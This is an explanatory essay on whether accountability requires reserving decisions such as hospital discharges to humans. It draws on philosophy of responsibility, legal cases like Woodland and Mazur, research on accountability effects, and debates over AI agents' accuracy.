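# Accountability as a reason to reserve decisions to humans

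## The argument that some decisions need a responsible person

Many people hold that certain decisions should stay with humans because someone has to answer for them. A defendant can ask a judge for the reasons behind a sentence, and a higher court can overturn the sentence and criticise the judge. According to the argument, if a computer program replaced the judge, the defendant would have nobody to ask, even if the program reached the right sentence more often. The argument predates AI agents, which are AI systems that act or make decisions towards a goal with little or no human direction at each step, but it has become more pressing as they have spread.

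The argument's best-known statement is a sheet of paper that people attribute to a 1979 IBM training course. It says that a computer "can never be held accountable" and therefore "must never make a management decision". Willison (2025), in *A computer can never be held accountable*, collected the little evidence there is of its origin. The image seems to have first appeared online in February 2017, in a tweet from an account called @bumblebike, whose owner confirmed that it came from internal training in 1979. Somebody had reportedly found the sheet among their father's work documents, and a flood destroyed it in 2019. Jonty Wareing, who answered Willison's public request for information, had written to the IBM Corporate Archives, which searched their collection several times and found nothing. Branch offices apparently often produced material that nobody archived. Bonderud (2025), in *AI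 decision-making*, an article for IBM's own website, credits the line to an "IBM Training Manual, 1979" and gives no further source.

Only one person's word supports the sheet's date and its attribution to IBM, and the surviving evidence does not settle who wrote it or what its author counted as a management decision. This uncertainty matters to the history of IBM but does not affect whether the argument is sound. The argument does need more steps than the sheet provides, because "must not decide" does not follow directly from "cannot be held accountable". For example, a reader could object that whoever handed the decision to the computer is surely accountable, and the sheet does not address this.

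### What accountability consists of

Mark Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration, complains that the word "accountability" has become a catch-all for good intentions, so *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines it narrowly, as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The forum is the person or body to which the actor must account, such as a patient, a court, a regulator, an employer or a parliament. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

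Suppose a doctor sends a man with chest pain home from an emergency department, and he has a heart attack that night but survives. The doctor is the actor and the patient is the nearest forum. She owes him an account, which means she must explain what she did in his case and why she thought it right. A leaflet on how the department handles chest pain would not be enough. He can ask whether she looked at the second blood test and why she did not keep him overnight. Then he can judge her answers, and either accept that the signs were misleading or conclude that she was careless.

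Finally, the physician may face consequences. The patient himself can do little more than refuse to see her again. But Bovens also allows for consequences imposed by others, as when an ombudsman exposes mismanagement and leaves it to parliament to act. The patient can likewise sue or complain to a disciplinary tribunal. The tribunal is then itself a forum, and Bovens describes it as trying to establish exactly how far this physician's own performance met the standards of her profession.

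The consequences only have to be possible, and most doctors who explain themselves to patients face none. Some scholars would drop this element and count explanation and debate as enough, but Bovens keeps it because the possibility of a sanction separates accounting for oneself from handing over information without commitment. For a similar reason, he does not count openness as accountability. A hospital could publish every discharge decision and its error rate, and the man with chest pain would still have nobody obliged to answer him. Accountability also differs from control. A protocol directs the doctor before a decision, while the account comes afterwards, although a doctor who expects questions will probably keep better notes and may well decide differently.

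Bovens allows the actor to be an organisation rather than an individual. He describes a common arrangement, hierarchical accountability, in which the person at the top answers to the outside world for everyone below. For example, a minister takes the blame in parliament for what civil servants did. The definition does not require the party who gives the account to be the one who made the decision, and much of the dispute about AI agents is about whether it should.

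### Senses of "responsible"

People who make the argument tend to use "accountable" and "responsible" interchangeably, but "responsible" has several meanings. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished four of them in a 1967 article, which he reprinted the next year in his book *Punishment and Responsibility*. He illustrated them with a story about a drunken sea captain, which Karin Boxer examines in a chapter of Pulman's *Hart on Responsibility*. The captain had role responsibility for the safety of his passengers and crew, a duty that came with his position. He got drunk every night and had causal responsibility for the loss of the ship. The doctors considered him responsible for his actions, despite rumours that he was insane, which is capacity responsibility. The courts found him responsible for his negligence and for the loss of life and property, which is legal liability. Hart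 also includes moral liability, and in his story the surviving captain is morally responsible for the deaths.

The captain always maintained that the winter storms were responsible. He may have been wrong about the facts, but he used the word correctly because, as Boxer points out, objects, natural forces and animals can all be responsible for an outcome in the causal sense.

Suppose that an AI agent discharged the man with chest pain, with no doctor involved. The agent was causally responsible for his going home, as a storm can be responsible for a wreck. Hardly anyone would deny this, but it doesn't settle whether the agent was responsible in any other sense. The head of the department has role responsibility for the care of everyone who comes through the door. The hospital may bear liability, meaning that it has to pay compensation whether or not anybody there was to blame. The disagreement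 about AI agents begins with capacity responsibility, which Boxer glosses roughly as the ability to appreciate reasons and act on them. A newspaper's statement that "the AI was responsible" could therefore be true in the causal sense but false in the others.

Hart sorted the uses of a word. David Shoemaker, a philosopher who works on blame, sorts moral responsibility itself. Shoemaker (2011), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, argues that a full theory has to explain three distinct conceptions:

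- **Attributability:** an act or attitude expresses who someone is, so that others may call the person generous or cowardly on the strength of it.
- **Answerability:** others may assess the reasons that the person takes to justify the act.
- **Accountability:** others may sanction the person for flouting a demand on which their relationship rests, whether by showing resentment, by public shaming or by something harsher.

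Shoemaker illustrates the difference with a married couple. Every year George gives Martha carnations, her least favourite flower, although she has dropped plenty of hints. She is disappointed in him but does nothing more about it. In the other version, she finds proof that he has been having affairs and swings a golf club at him. Shoemaker considers George merely answerable for the carnations but accountable for the affairs.

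Angela Smith rejects the distinction. In *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2012), a reply under the same main title, she argues that George is answerable in both cases and that the affairs are just a much worse failing. She imagines Martha losing patience over the carnations and telling George so with open resentment. Neither George nor what he did has changed, so Martha's outburst cannot have moved him from one kind of responsibility to another. Smith holds that there is only one kind of moral responsibility, which is being open, in principle, to a demand to justify something. That demand makes sense only where the thing reflects the person's own judgement about reasons. A short man who is asked why he is so short can at most explain his height, not justify it, because it doesn't reflect his judgement.

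Smith seems to be right about George, but the disagreement has practical consequences for the argument about AI agents. Shoemaker's later book, *Responsibility From the Margins*, ties each type of responsibility to a separate set of capacities, so the same agent can be responsible in one way but not in another. He has people with dementia or psychopathy in mind, but if he is right, an AI agent might someday be answerable without being accountable. If Smith is right, there is a single threshold, and anything that cannot be asked to justify itself is not responsible in any sense.

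The relationship Bovens describes involves two of Shoemaker's three conceptions. An actor who gives an account in person must be answerable, meaning open to demands for their own reasons and able to give them. The consequences correspond to what Shoemaker calls accountability. But Bovens describes institutions as well as people, and a ministry can answer to an audit office without anyone deciding whether it has a character or a will.

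### The argument, premise by premise

With these distinctions in hand, the steps missing from the IBM sheet look like this:

1. For some decisions, the people affected have a claim to an accountable decision-maker.
2. Being accountable takes certain capacities and a certain standing.
3. AI agents lack those capacities and that standing.
4. Greater accuracy does not supply them.
5. Nobody can properly answer for a decision that they did not make or control.
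6. So a human must make these decisions.

The claim in premise 1 is a claim to protection. *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun 2025) compares people who live with the decisions of AI systems to the English barons of 1215, who could neither question their king's actions nor punish him for them. Magna Carta gave them a forum of twenty-five barons, any four of whom could bring a grievance to the king and demand redress, backed by the threat of armed force. The philosopher Trystan Goetze gives a more everyday example in *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making*, a Blog of the APA post that starts from the IBM sheet. A bank customer whose loan application fails can ask the financial adviser for reasons and, if the reasons are bad, complain to the adviser's supervisor or to a regulator.

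Premise 1 covers only "some decisions", and people who accept it disagree about which ones. Guy Pearce, a consultant whom Bonderud interviewed for the IBM article, treats loans as low-stakes decisions, where the worst outcome is a default and a lawsuit. His high-stakes example is the order in which a hospital sees its patients, because a mistake there can kill someone. At this stage, the argument requires only that at least one decision needs a responsible person.

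Premise 2 combines capacities with standing. The capacities are those of Hart's sane captain and Smith's answerable agent: having reasons, being able to give them, and understanding a forum's judgement. Standing depends on position. A doctor has a licence that a tribunal can take away, holds an office with duties, and is a legal person whom a patient can sue. Capacities and standing can each exist without the other. A gifted medical student may have all of the doctor's capacities but none of her standing as a physician, while a doctor with advancing dementia may keep the licence for some time after losing the capacities.

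Premise 3 has a stronger and a weaker version. The IBM sheet states the stronger one, that a computer can "never" be held accountable. Goetze is confident only that no existing computer system has the capacities that moral agency requires. The weaker version is enough to support a rule about present systems, but that rule would need revisiting as the systems changed.

Premise 4 is a reply to the objection that a good enough machine would leave nothing to answer for. Accuracy is the share of decisions, measured over many cases, that match a stated standard of correctness. Goetze holds that the problem persists however accurate a system is, since even the most accurate one will sometimes err, and a technically correct output can still do harm. Someone has to be accountable in those cases too.

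Premise 5 comes from the ordinary philosophical account of moral responsibility, which Goetze sets out as two conditions. To be responsible for something, a person must have been in control of the actions that caused it (the control condition) and in a position to know what they were doing (the epistemic condition). In the case of the man with chest pain who was discharged by an AI agent, the doctor on shift never saw him, the head of the department could not have predicted what the agent would do with his test results, and the engineers who built the agent had never heard of him. If none of them meets the conditions, there is what philosophers call a responsibility gap, where it seems that someone should be responsible for a harm but nobody qualifies.

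### The answerable party and the human decision

Without premise 5, the argument supports only the answerable-party requirement, which is that some identifiable person or organisation must answer for the decision to send the patient home. Premise 1 gives him a claim to someone accountable for that decision, and premises 2 to 4 establish that the AI agent cannot be that someone, however accurate it is. The requirement leaves open who or what makes the decision.

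A hospital could therefore meet the requirement while an AI agent discharged every patient. It might require its medical director to explain each contested discharge to the patient, take the patient's questions, and go before the tribunal if the patient complained. In Kun's model of accountable AI, a forum similarly questions a responsible party about the system and can sanction that party. Bovens's minister also answers for decisions that civil servants made.

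The requirement that the responsible person be identifiable is important. Bovens describes a "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to a decision that an outsider cannot tell who contributed what. Pearce likewise warns that in companies that use AI, "shared accountability often leads to no accountability". A hospital that told the patient that everyone involved was responsible would not have given him anyone in particular to hold accountable.

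Premise 5 rules out the medical director. She did not examine the man, and we are assuming she had no control over the agent's verdict on him. She could accept liability by paying him or resigning, but she still could not answer for the decision, because she had no reasons of her own for sending this patient home. She can only report how the agent works and why the hospital bought it. If the decision must have someone who can properly answer for it, if only its maker can do so, and if an AI agent cannot, then a human has to make it. This conclusion, line 6 of the argument, is the human-decision requirement.

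It is fairer to read premise 1 as a claim to have someone answer for the decision, and premise 5 as the explanation of why that must be the one who made it. Read strictly, the phrase "accountable decision-maker" in premise 1 means that whatever makes the decision must itself be accountable. Premises 1 to 3 would then exclude the AI agent on their own, and premise 5 would be unnecessary. But nobody who is content with an answerable medical director would accept premise 1 on that reading, so the argument would assume what is in dispute.

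Even if premise 5 is granted, line 6 does not quite follow. The premise covers decisions that a person did not make *or control*, and a person can control a decision without making it. A doctor might set the thresholds at which the agent discharges patients, or keep the power to stop any discharge before the patient leaves. If that counts as control, she can answer for the outcome and the agent can go on deciding. To reach line 6, a defender of the argument needs a demanding notion of control, one close to making the decision oneself. The defender also has to address organisations, since a hospital could claim to have made the decision through its AI agent, much as it makes other decisions through its staff.

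The choice between the two requirements affects how many errors are made. If the agent wrongly sent home one patient in a thousand and the doctors wrongly sent home three, the answerable-party requirement would allow the hospital to use the agent, provided that someone answered for its errors. Under the human-decision requirement, the doctors would keep making the decisions, and two more patients in every thousand would be wrongly sent home.

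## Why greater accuracy does not create accountability

According to Premise 4, making an AI agent more accurate does not give it the capacities and standing that accountability requires. This is hard to deny if taken literally. People who reject the premise usually mean that the missing accountability stops mattering once an agent makes few enough mistakes.

### A rate over many cases and a claim about one

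Suppose a hospital decides 10,000 times whether to send a patient with chest pain home, and the only possible mistake is to discharge someone who should have stayed. The doctors make this mistake 300 times (97% accuracy), an AI agent makes it 100 times (99%), and an improved version of the agent makes it 10 times (99.9%). Patients as a group are much better off with the improved agent than with the doctors, because 290 fewer of them go home when they shouldn't.

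The ten people whom the improved agent fails may not be among the 300 whom the doctors would have failed. If the two groups do not overlap, the hospital has spared 300 people and harmed ten whom a doctor would have kept in hospital. The agent is better than the doctors overall, but each of these ten would have been better off with a doctor.

Each of the ten can still ask what happened in his own case, including which test results the agent had and what it did with them. He can ask the hospital to treat him, correct his records and compensate him. He can also ask the people who chose the agent whether they knew of any fault in it, and why they set the threshold for discharge where they did. These demands are no weaker because he shares them with nine other people instead of 299. (Whether a better average record satisfies the standard of care, the conduct that the law expects of a competent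 professional, is a separate legal question.)

The hospital could reply that its agent is right 99.9% of the time. This is a good answer to a regulator who asks why the hospital uses the agent, because that choice affects all 10,000 patients and the error rate is the obvious evidence for judging it. But the patient asked why he was sent home, and the error rate does not explain that decision.

The accuracy rate can't even show whether the hospital handled his case properly. Suppose six of the ten mistakes involved test results that would have misled any doctor. In three others, the hospital's software attached another patient's blood test to the file. In the last, the agent failed in a way that engineers had reported a month earlier, and the hospital had put off the repair. The hospital may have done nothing wrong in the first six cases, but it has a lot to explain in the other four. If all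 ten mistakes had come from the postponed repair, the accuracy rate would still be 99.9%. Some of the 9,990 correct decisions may hide failures too. For example, the software might have swapped the blood tests of two patients who were both well.

Someone has to check individual cases to find the ten patients affected by mistakes. A patient who has just been discharged knows only that the chance of a mistake was about one in a thousand. The hospital knows there were ten mistakes only because somebody did those checks, and it may miss patients who die at home or go to a different hospital. Complaints and inquiries are therefore part of how a hospital learns its error rate.

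### Statistical evidence about a particular case

Legal philosophers have long debated a similar gap between how often something happens and what happened in a particular case. Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, imagines a Mrs Smith who swerves to avoid a weaving taxi, hits a parked car and breaks both legs. She could not see the taxi's colour, but a company called Red Cab ran six of every ten taxis on the road that night, so the probability that one of its taxis caused the accident is 0.6. Civil courts usually require only that a claim be more probable than not, yet most people are uncomfortable making Red Cab pay on this evidence.

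The probability is much higher in Thomson's criminal case than in Red Cab. Tice and Simonson each try to kill the same man with a shotgun, without knowing of each other's plans. Tice fires 95 pellets and Simonson fires five. A single pellet kills the victim, and the probability that it came from Tice's gun is 0.95. Tice is plainly guilty of attempted murder, but Thomson expects her readers to be at least as uneasy about convicting him of murder as they were about Red Cab.

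Thomson suspects that people in these cases want evidence with a suitable causal connection to the alleged fact, which lawyers call individualized evidence. If a witness said that the cab looked red, the cab's being red would explain why it looked that way to him. Red Cab's share of the traffic has no such connection to the accident. Thomson concedes that eyewitnesses can be less reliable than statistics, so individualized evidence must be valuable for some reason other than making the claim more probable.

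Thomson compares the case to a lottery. Alfred knows that Bert holds five of the hundred tickets and concludes that Bert will lose. Bert does lose, but Alfred did not *know* that he would. Selling more tickets could make Bert's loss as probable as anyone liked, and Alfred still would not know. In a second case, Alice learns that the ticket seller tore up Bertha's stub before the draw. That fact guarantees Bertha's loss, whereas Alfred was merely lucky to be right. Thomson argues that a jury that convicted Tice on the pellet count would be in Alfred's position, because it would have a good reason for its verdict but it would be "just luck" if the verdict were true. She thinks that people who insist on individualized evidence feel, "not without reason", that it is unjust to impose liability on that basis.

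This reluctance makes verdicts less accurate. If a hundred cases like Mrs Smith's came to court, a judge who always found against Red Cab would be right in about sixty, while one who always found for it would be right in about forty. Anyone who sides with the second judge either thinks that accuracy is not all that matters in a verdict or is making a mistake. *Against the Alleged Insufficiency of Statistical Evidence* (Krauss, 2022) argues that it is a mistake and that statistical evidence is sufficient for a conviction or a finding of liability. Ross reports that psychologists have reproduced the reluctance in experiments, calling it the Wells effect, and that philosophers have proposed many competing explanations, of which Thomson's is only one. Thomson herself called it a very hard question why individualized evidence should make people less reluctant. Her argument supports the claim that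 people want more than a high probability better than it supports any particular account of what else they want.

The hospital's 99.9% accuracy figure is related to the patient's discharge much as the number of tickets is related to Bert's loss. It makes a mistake improbable but has no connection with what happened to the patient's blood test. The figure also no longer fits his case, because he had a heart attack on the night he went home, and surely far more than one in a thousand such patients were wrongly discharged.

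The comparison with Thomson is limited because she is concerned with imposing liability, while the hospital would be using its error rate to avoid it. A defendant does not normally have to prove anything, so the hospital might win a lawsuit without explaining the discharge. But it would not have given an account in Bovens's sense, which requires the actor to explain its conduct.

By Thomson's standard, an agent can have good evidence about each patient. Damage to the heart releases proteins into the blood, so a raised level on a blood test has the kind of causal connection she is looking for, whoever reads the test. She also allows that statistics can be individualized. In her example, an employer's workforce differs sharply in racial composition from the local population. The difference suggests an intention to discriminate, which would also explain why the employer turned down a particular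 applicant. The patient still lacks someone to go through the evidence about his case with him after the decision, but an investigator could do that whether a doctor or an agent had made it.

### Masley's objection

The most serious challenge to premise 4 is that all this is true but doesn't matter much. Andy Masley makes it in *It's much easier to hold computers accountable*, a blog post about the IBM sheet. He suggests that people who repeat the slogan really mean that nobody can socially punish a computer. He agrees that nobody can, but he regards punishment as a means of improving behaviour or preventing harm, and a clumsy one, since many people behave terribly even after being punished.

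Masley argues that computers allow something far more effective than social punishment. An owner can monitor them constantly, take them out of service at the first sign of trouble and rewrite whatever went wrong. He asks readers to imagine a manager who notices that Martha keeps giving wrong answers, so he operates on her brain, finds the fault and rewires it. This would work better than punishing her socially, but it would be deeply evil. People do the equivalent to computers all the time, so Masley sees no reason to want social punishment for them.

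His main example is a Waymo, a driverless taxi, that ran over a cat in San Francisco. He estimates that human drivers probably run over 75 to 150 times as many animals over the same distance. Many of those drivers leave before anyone can read the number plate, whereas a Waymo has cameras recording its surroundings and the brand painted on its side. Bad publicity costs the company money, which gives it a strong incentive to improve its cars. In Florida, by contrast, a person who kills someone while driving drunk can eventually drive again if it was a first offence.

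The objection is at least as strong in the hospital. When a doctor wrongly discharges a patient, she and perhaps a few colleagues may learn from it. When the agent makes the same mistake, engineers can find the fault and correct it for every later patient, and such corrections could be how the number of mistakes fell from 100 to 10. If the purpose of accountability is to reduce mistakes, the hospital has found a better way to achieve it. The ten patients still wrongly discharged have suffered a misfortune, but accountable doctors would have wrongly discharged 300.

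One reader commented that this sounds more like quality control than accountability, since destroying a contaminated batch of medicine isn't a punishment. Masley agreed and replied that quality control is what people are really aiming for with accountability. He also agreed with the reader that the company, not the car, is responsible in the Waymo case. Masley disputes that a decision becomes less accountable when a computer makes it, but he doesn't oppose requiring an answerable party, and he writes in his post that people shouldn't use computers to dodge accountability.

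Other readers raised harder problems, one of which is that an agent's owner makes the correction and outsiders may be unable to see it. One commenter imagined a recruiter named Alice who rejects everyone whose name starts with B. If the company fires her, the public can be fairly confident that the problem is gone. If Alice is a program and the company says it has fixed the program, rejected applicants have only the company's word. The patient with chest pain would be in the same position if the hospital told him it had updated its agent.

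The owner may also not want to fix anything. Another commenter described a health insurer that wants to deny as many claims as possible. It would struggle to persuade a doctor to go along with this, because she could lose her licence and the correspondence would leave a paper trail. It could much more easily train an AI system to have the same preference. The insurer's ability to monitor and reprogram the system would not help patients, since the system would already be doing what the insurer wants. Someone replied that this applies to any product a corporation sells, and that governments and markets can influence corporations. That is fair, but their influence depends on someone outside the company being able to demand an account from it.

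Owners can also manipulate the accuracy figure. Tetlock and Mellers, in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, a chapter about intelligence analysts, warn that managers could inflate their accuracy scores by giving analysts more easy predictions to make or by reclassifying errors as "almost right". They cite division managers at the food company H. J. Heinz, who received bonuses only if earnings rose from the previous year and produced steady growth partly by shifting the dates of shipments. A hospital could similarly cut the improved agent's error rate from 0.1% to 0.05%, without making the agent any better, by giving it another 10,000 patients who were obviously well.

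These replies show that Masley's argument relies on a well-meaning owner, but not that he is wrong about the purpose of accountability. The objection in each is that bad behaviour might continue. An independent auditor with access to the system could check the repair, look for the hidden preference and recount the errors. If the audit worked, someone who cares only about behaviour would have no remaining objection.

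Some commenters gave a reply that does not depend on behaviour in this way. They took accountability to mean being able to explain a decision. One wrote that a human driver's memory of an accident may be partly reconstructed but is still based on thinking that took place, while an AI system might produce a plausible story with no connection to its computation. Another answered that engineers can replay a driverless car's data and see how it classified the cat, which is more than most drivers can offer. The second commenter has a point about self-driving cars, but a recording helps the cat's owner only if someone is obliged to show it to her and answer her questions about it. She may want those answers even if the company has already fixed every car.

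### When accountability improves human judgement

If accountability is a means to better decisions, experiments can test how well it works, and they give some support to Masley's low opinion of social punishment. In *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed research on how people's judgements change when they expect to have to justify them. They found that accountability can reduce biases in people's thinking, leave them unchanged or make them worse, depending mainly on the kind of accountability.

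Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who co-wrote the review, said in an interview published by Government Executive (2017) that only "quite specialized, carefully crafted forms" of accountability make people more self-critical and more resistant to bias. For this to work, people need to know before they decide that they will have to answer to an audience. They should respect that audience but not know its views, and they should feel no pressure to defend what they have already said or done.

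Suppose a doctor knows that the head of her department dislikes full wards. The easiest way to prepare for his questions is to discharge more patients. If she instead expects to answer to a panel whose opinions she can't guess, she does better to look for weaknesses in her own reasoning before anyone else does. If she is questioned only after she has sent a patient home, she already has a decision to defend and a motive to find reasons it was right.

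Tetlock and Mellers list both helpful and harmful effects of accountability. Researchers have found that in some conditions, accountable people estimate probabilities more accurately, take contrary evidence more seriously and are less inclined to flatter themselves. In others, they become defensive, put more resources into failing projects, let uninformative details distract them or avoid risk indiscriminately.

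The effects of accountability also depend on whether people have to justify how they decided or how the decision turned out. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, note that the experiments, including those in the 1999 review, tend to favour accountability for the process. People who expected questions about their method searched for information more thoroughly and were less likely to persist with a losing investment. One proposed explanation is that accountability for outcomes raises stress without giving guidance, while people who have to defend only their method can feel safe as long as it is sound. In one set of experiments, however, accountability for outcomes made people worse at simple analytical tasks but better at tasks that called for holistic judgement.

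Patil and colleagues doubt that these results carry over to real organisations. In most of the experiments, participants did not know which procedures their evaluators preferred, so they had to think of a method that anyone would find defensible. Employees usually know the approved procedure and can follow it even when it is a poor one. The experimenters may also have treated participants accountable for their process with more respect, by offering them an interview about their thinking, while some of those accountable for outcomes received only a bonus for good results.

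Studies of working professionals have also produced mixed results. The research group Accountable Governance describes an experiment with professional regulators, which found that accountability may improve their recall and keep them from giving too much weight to whatever they saw last. In *Do the Right Thing*, staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability sometimes led them to emphasise information acceptable to the people they answered to, instead of the most accurate information.

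A defender of human decisions therefore can't assume that doctors decide better because patients can question them. Some arrangements for questioning doctors would improve their decisions, and others would make them worse. Even the helpful ones would have to prevent 290 of the doctors' 300 mistakes to match the improved agent, and nothing in this research suggests an effect of that size. If accountability matters only because it makes decisions more accurate, there is a stronger case for giving the decisions to an agent that is already more accurate.

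### Accuracy and explanation in medicine

The philosopher Alex John London made a related argument in a 2019 article for the *Hastings Center Report*, a bioethics journal. Critics had objected to AI systems that diagnose accurately but can't explain their conclusions. London replied that opaque decisions are common in medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone understood how it worked. He argued that when knowledge of causes is incomplete, as it often is in medicine, explaining a result can matter less than being able to produce it and verify its accuracy.

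Joshua Hatherley, Robert Sparrow and Mark Howard later defended explainable systems in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that a system's benefits depend on how doctors and patients interpret its output, so preferring the most accurate opaque system could harm patients. This is a reasonable warning against judging a system by its accuracy alone. But the argument is still about patients' health, and it would lose its force if an opaque system had better results in practice.

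London's aspirin example also shows that being unable to explain a mechanism is different from being unable to answer for a decision. A doctor in 1950 could not have told her patient how aspirin relieved his pain, but she could have told him why she prescribed it, what she knew about its record and whether she had asked about his stomach ulcer. London may well be right that medicine can do without an explanation of how a treatment or a system works, but the patient may still need someone who gives reasons for using it on him.

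In *Understanding-First AI Engineering*, Zhu, Lu and Ding (2026) argue that human understanding has value apart from correcting errors. Even when an AI system performs and checks a task more reliably without additional human intervention, they argue, people still need to understand enough to decide what they want and to deliberate about shared priorities, and the system may have an explanation that no person understands. They also hold that delegating a technical judgement to AI does not settle who should answer for the consequences. They propose a way to design systems and illustrate it with hypothetical cases, so this is a philosophical position, not an experimental finding. They do not conclude that humans must keep the authority to decide, and they allow that future institutions may assign responsibility differently.

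### Instrumental and relational value

Masley takes an instrumental view of accountability, valuing it only for its effects. On a relational view, accountability is also part of how people ought to treat each other. Someone who has exercised power over another person owes that person reasons, and failing to give them is a further wrong even if giving them would have improved nothing.

Shoemaker's married couple can illustrate the difference between accuracy and accountability. Suppose that George, after his affairs, took a drug that made him incapable of having another. He would be faithful from then on, but Martha would still have questions for him about the affairs, and it would be odd for him to answer that he had taken the drug. One of Masley's commenters objected to this way of thinking, saying that making an unconscious machine suffer is pointless and certainly less important than saving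 lives. That is a good objection to revenge on machines, but the patient with chest pain can demand an answer from the hospital, which chose to let the agent decide about him, without wanting the agent to suffer.

Some evidence suggests that the relationship also matters to those who give accounts. Schillemans and Aleksovska studied 761 decisions by administrative leaders in Denmark under forms of accountability that carried no punishment. A combination of external incentives and relational motives best explained the leaders' decisions, which suggests that accountability can influence people without the threat of punishment. The study does not establish the relational view, however, because it measured effects on decisions, and an instrumentalist can accept using relational motives to improve decisions.

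The importance of premise 4 depends on which view is right. If accountability is valuable only as a way to reduce errors, the premise is true but does not help the argument. Greater accuracy would not make the agent accountable, but it would remove the reason for wanting it to be, so premise 1 would lose its support. An instrumentalist can also value accountability for other purposes, however. It gets individual patients compensated, exposes owners who prefer not to fix their systems and uncovers errors that the official count has missed. The agent's accuracy does none of these things, so premise 4 keeps some of its force until audits, insurance or some other arrangement does them instead.

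On the relational view, the premise holds at any level of accuracy. The ten patients affected by the agent's mistakes have the same claim to an account as the 300 affected by the doctors' mistakes would have had. So does a patient who was correctly discharged but wants to know why. The view leaves open how much this claim weighs against preventing 290 mistakes. Someone could fully accept it and still choose the agent, provided that a person from the hospital met with each of the ten and answered their questions. To rule that out, the argument needs premise 5, that nobody at the hospital could properly answer for a decision the agent made.

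## Professional responsibility: delegating the work and keeping the duty

A partner in a law firm may answer for hundreds of letters she neither wrote nor read. If premise 5 is right, and nobody can properly answer for a decision they did not make or control, then either she controls those letters in some way or she cannot properly answer for them. Lawyers, doctors and engineers have long delegated work to less qualified people, and their rules for delegating are a good test of the premise.

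### What a professional takes on

A licence brings obligations that an equally skilled amateur does not have. The professional owes each client a standard of care, and a client can sue her if she falls below it. English courts have held since *Bolam*, a 1957 case about electroconvulsive therapy, that a doctor meets the standard if she follows a practice that a responsible body of doctors accepts as proper. Forty years later, in *Bolitho*, the House of Lords added that the practice must stand up to logical scrutiny. Both tests concern conduct, so a doctor who sends home a man with a heart attack has not been negligent if competent colleagues would have done the same.

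Professionals also owe duties to people other than the client. A solicitor must not mislead the court even if a client would gain from it, and American engineers must put public safety ahead of an employer's wishes. Professional bodies and tribunals enforce these duties, and they can fine people or end their careers whether or not anyone has suffered a loss. The Solicitors Regulation Authority, which licenses solicitors in England and Wales, says in its guidance *Effective supervision* that a serious failure of supervision may lead to enforcement even if no client was harmed. Solicitors must also be able to justify their decisions and actions to show that they have followed the regulator's rules, so being answerable for their work is a condition of keeping their licence.

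Law firms must carry insurance so that a client who wins compensation can collect it. Professionals also sign their work, and engineers stamp drawings with a personal seal. Everyone can then see which person to ask, which is one way to address the problem of many hands that Bovens described.

### Woodland and the duty that cannot be delegated

In July 2000, a ten-year-old girl got into difficulties during a school swimming lesson in Essex and suffered a serious brain injury. She later alleged that the swimming teacher and the lifeguard had been negligent. The education authority responsible for her school employed neither of them, but had a contract with Mrs Stopford, whose business, Direct Swimming Services, supplied both.

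Under vicarious liability, an employer has to pay for wrongs its employees commit in their work, but not for those of truly independent contractors. The girl's lawyers therefore argued that the authority owed her a non-delegable duty, which it could have someone else perform but would remain responsible for. Two lower courts rejected the argument, but the UK Supreme Court accepted it in *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013) and let her claim go forward.

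Lord Sumption, who gave the main judgment, contrasted a duty to be careful in what one does oneself with a duty to make sure that whoever does the work is careful. An organisation with the second duty can usually delegate the work, but "the duty itself remains the defendant's". He regarded such duties as exceptional. Leaving aside cases about hazards, he found that they share five features:

1. The claimant is a patient, a child or someone else who is especially vulnerable or dependent on the defendant.
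2. The claimant was already in the defendant's care, in a relationship that gave the defendant a positive duty to protect them.
3. The claimant has no control over how the defendant performs that duty.
4. The defendant has delegated a function that is an integral part of the duty, along with its care of the claimant.
5. The delegate was negligent in performing that function, rather than in some side matter.

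A man with chest pain fits the first three once an emergency department has accepted him as a patient. The fourth limits liability. Lord Sumption approved an earlier decision that a hospital was not liable for an outside laboratory it had hired to analyse a tissue sample, because the hospital was not treating the patient.

*Woodland* supports a strong form of the answerable-party requirement, which an organisation cannot escape by hiring a careful contractor, but it does not refute premise 5. The case appears to conflict with that premise because the authority did not make the swimming teacher's decisions, and Lord Sumption said that a defendant with such a duty is liable even though it may have no control over the place where the injury happens. Its liability depends on having had control over the child and passed that control to someone else. A defender of premise 5 can reply that this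 is a rule about liability. The authority can pay the girl, but it has no reasons of its own for what the lifeguard did at the poolside.

A court would have to go further to apply the case to an AI agent, because the fifth feature requires a negligent delegate and software has no legal duty to be careful. The court might instead ask whether the agent's work was as good as a careful person's would have been. Lord Sumption quoted a remark by Lord Browne-Wilkinson that gives this approach a little support. Lord Browne-Wilkinson said that a hospital can breach its duty to a patient through the act of a staff member who owed the patient no separate duty, though he was talking about human staff.

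### Mazur and the meaning of control

A dispute about unpaid legal fees led the English courts to decide how closely a solicitor must control delegated work. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer sets out the facts in *Court Of Appeal Confirms Unauthorised Individuals Can Lawfully Perform Tasks* (2026). Charles Russell Speechlys hired a second firm to recover fees from two former clients, Julia Mazur and Jerome Stuart. The second firm's head of commercial litigation signed the particulars of claim, although he had no practising certificate. Mazur and Stuart objected because the Legal Services Act 2007 reserves the "conduct of litigation" to authorised people and makes it a crime to carry it on without authorisation.

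On 16 September 2025, the High Court ruled that unauthorised staff could support a solicitor in conducting litigation but could not conduct it themselves, even under the solicitor's supervision. *The Mazur judgment*, by the law firm Foot Anstey, describes the alarm this caused, because routine delegation now looked like a possible criminal offence. The ruling required a qualified person to do the work as well as take responsibility for it, much as the human-decision requirement would for a discharge from hospital.

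On 31 March 2026, the Court of Appeal reversed the ruling in its judgment in *CILEX and others v. Mazur and others* (2026). In the lead judgment, Sir Colin Birss divided the phrase in the Act into two parts. "Conduct of litigation" refers to the tasks, such as starting a claim, while "carry on" refers to directing and controlling those tasks and being responsible for them. A paralegal can therefore perform any of the tasks on a solicitor's behalf, and the solicitor is still the one carrying on the litigation.

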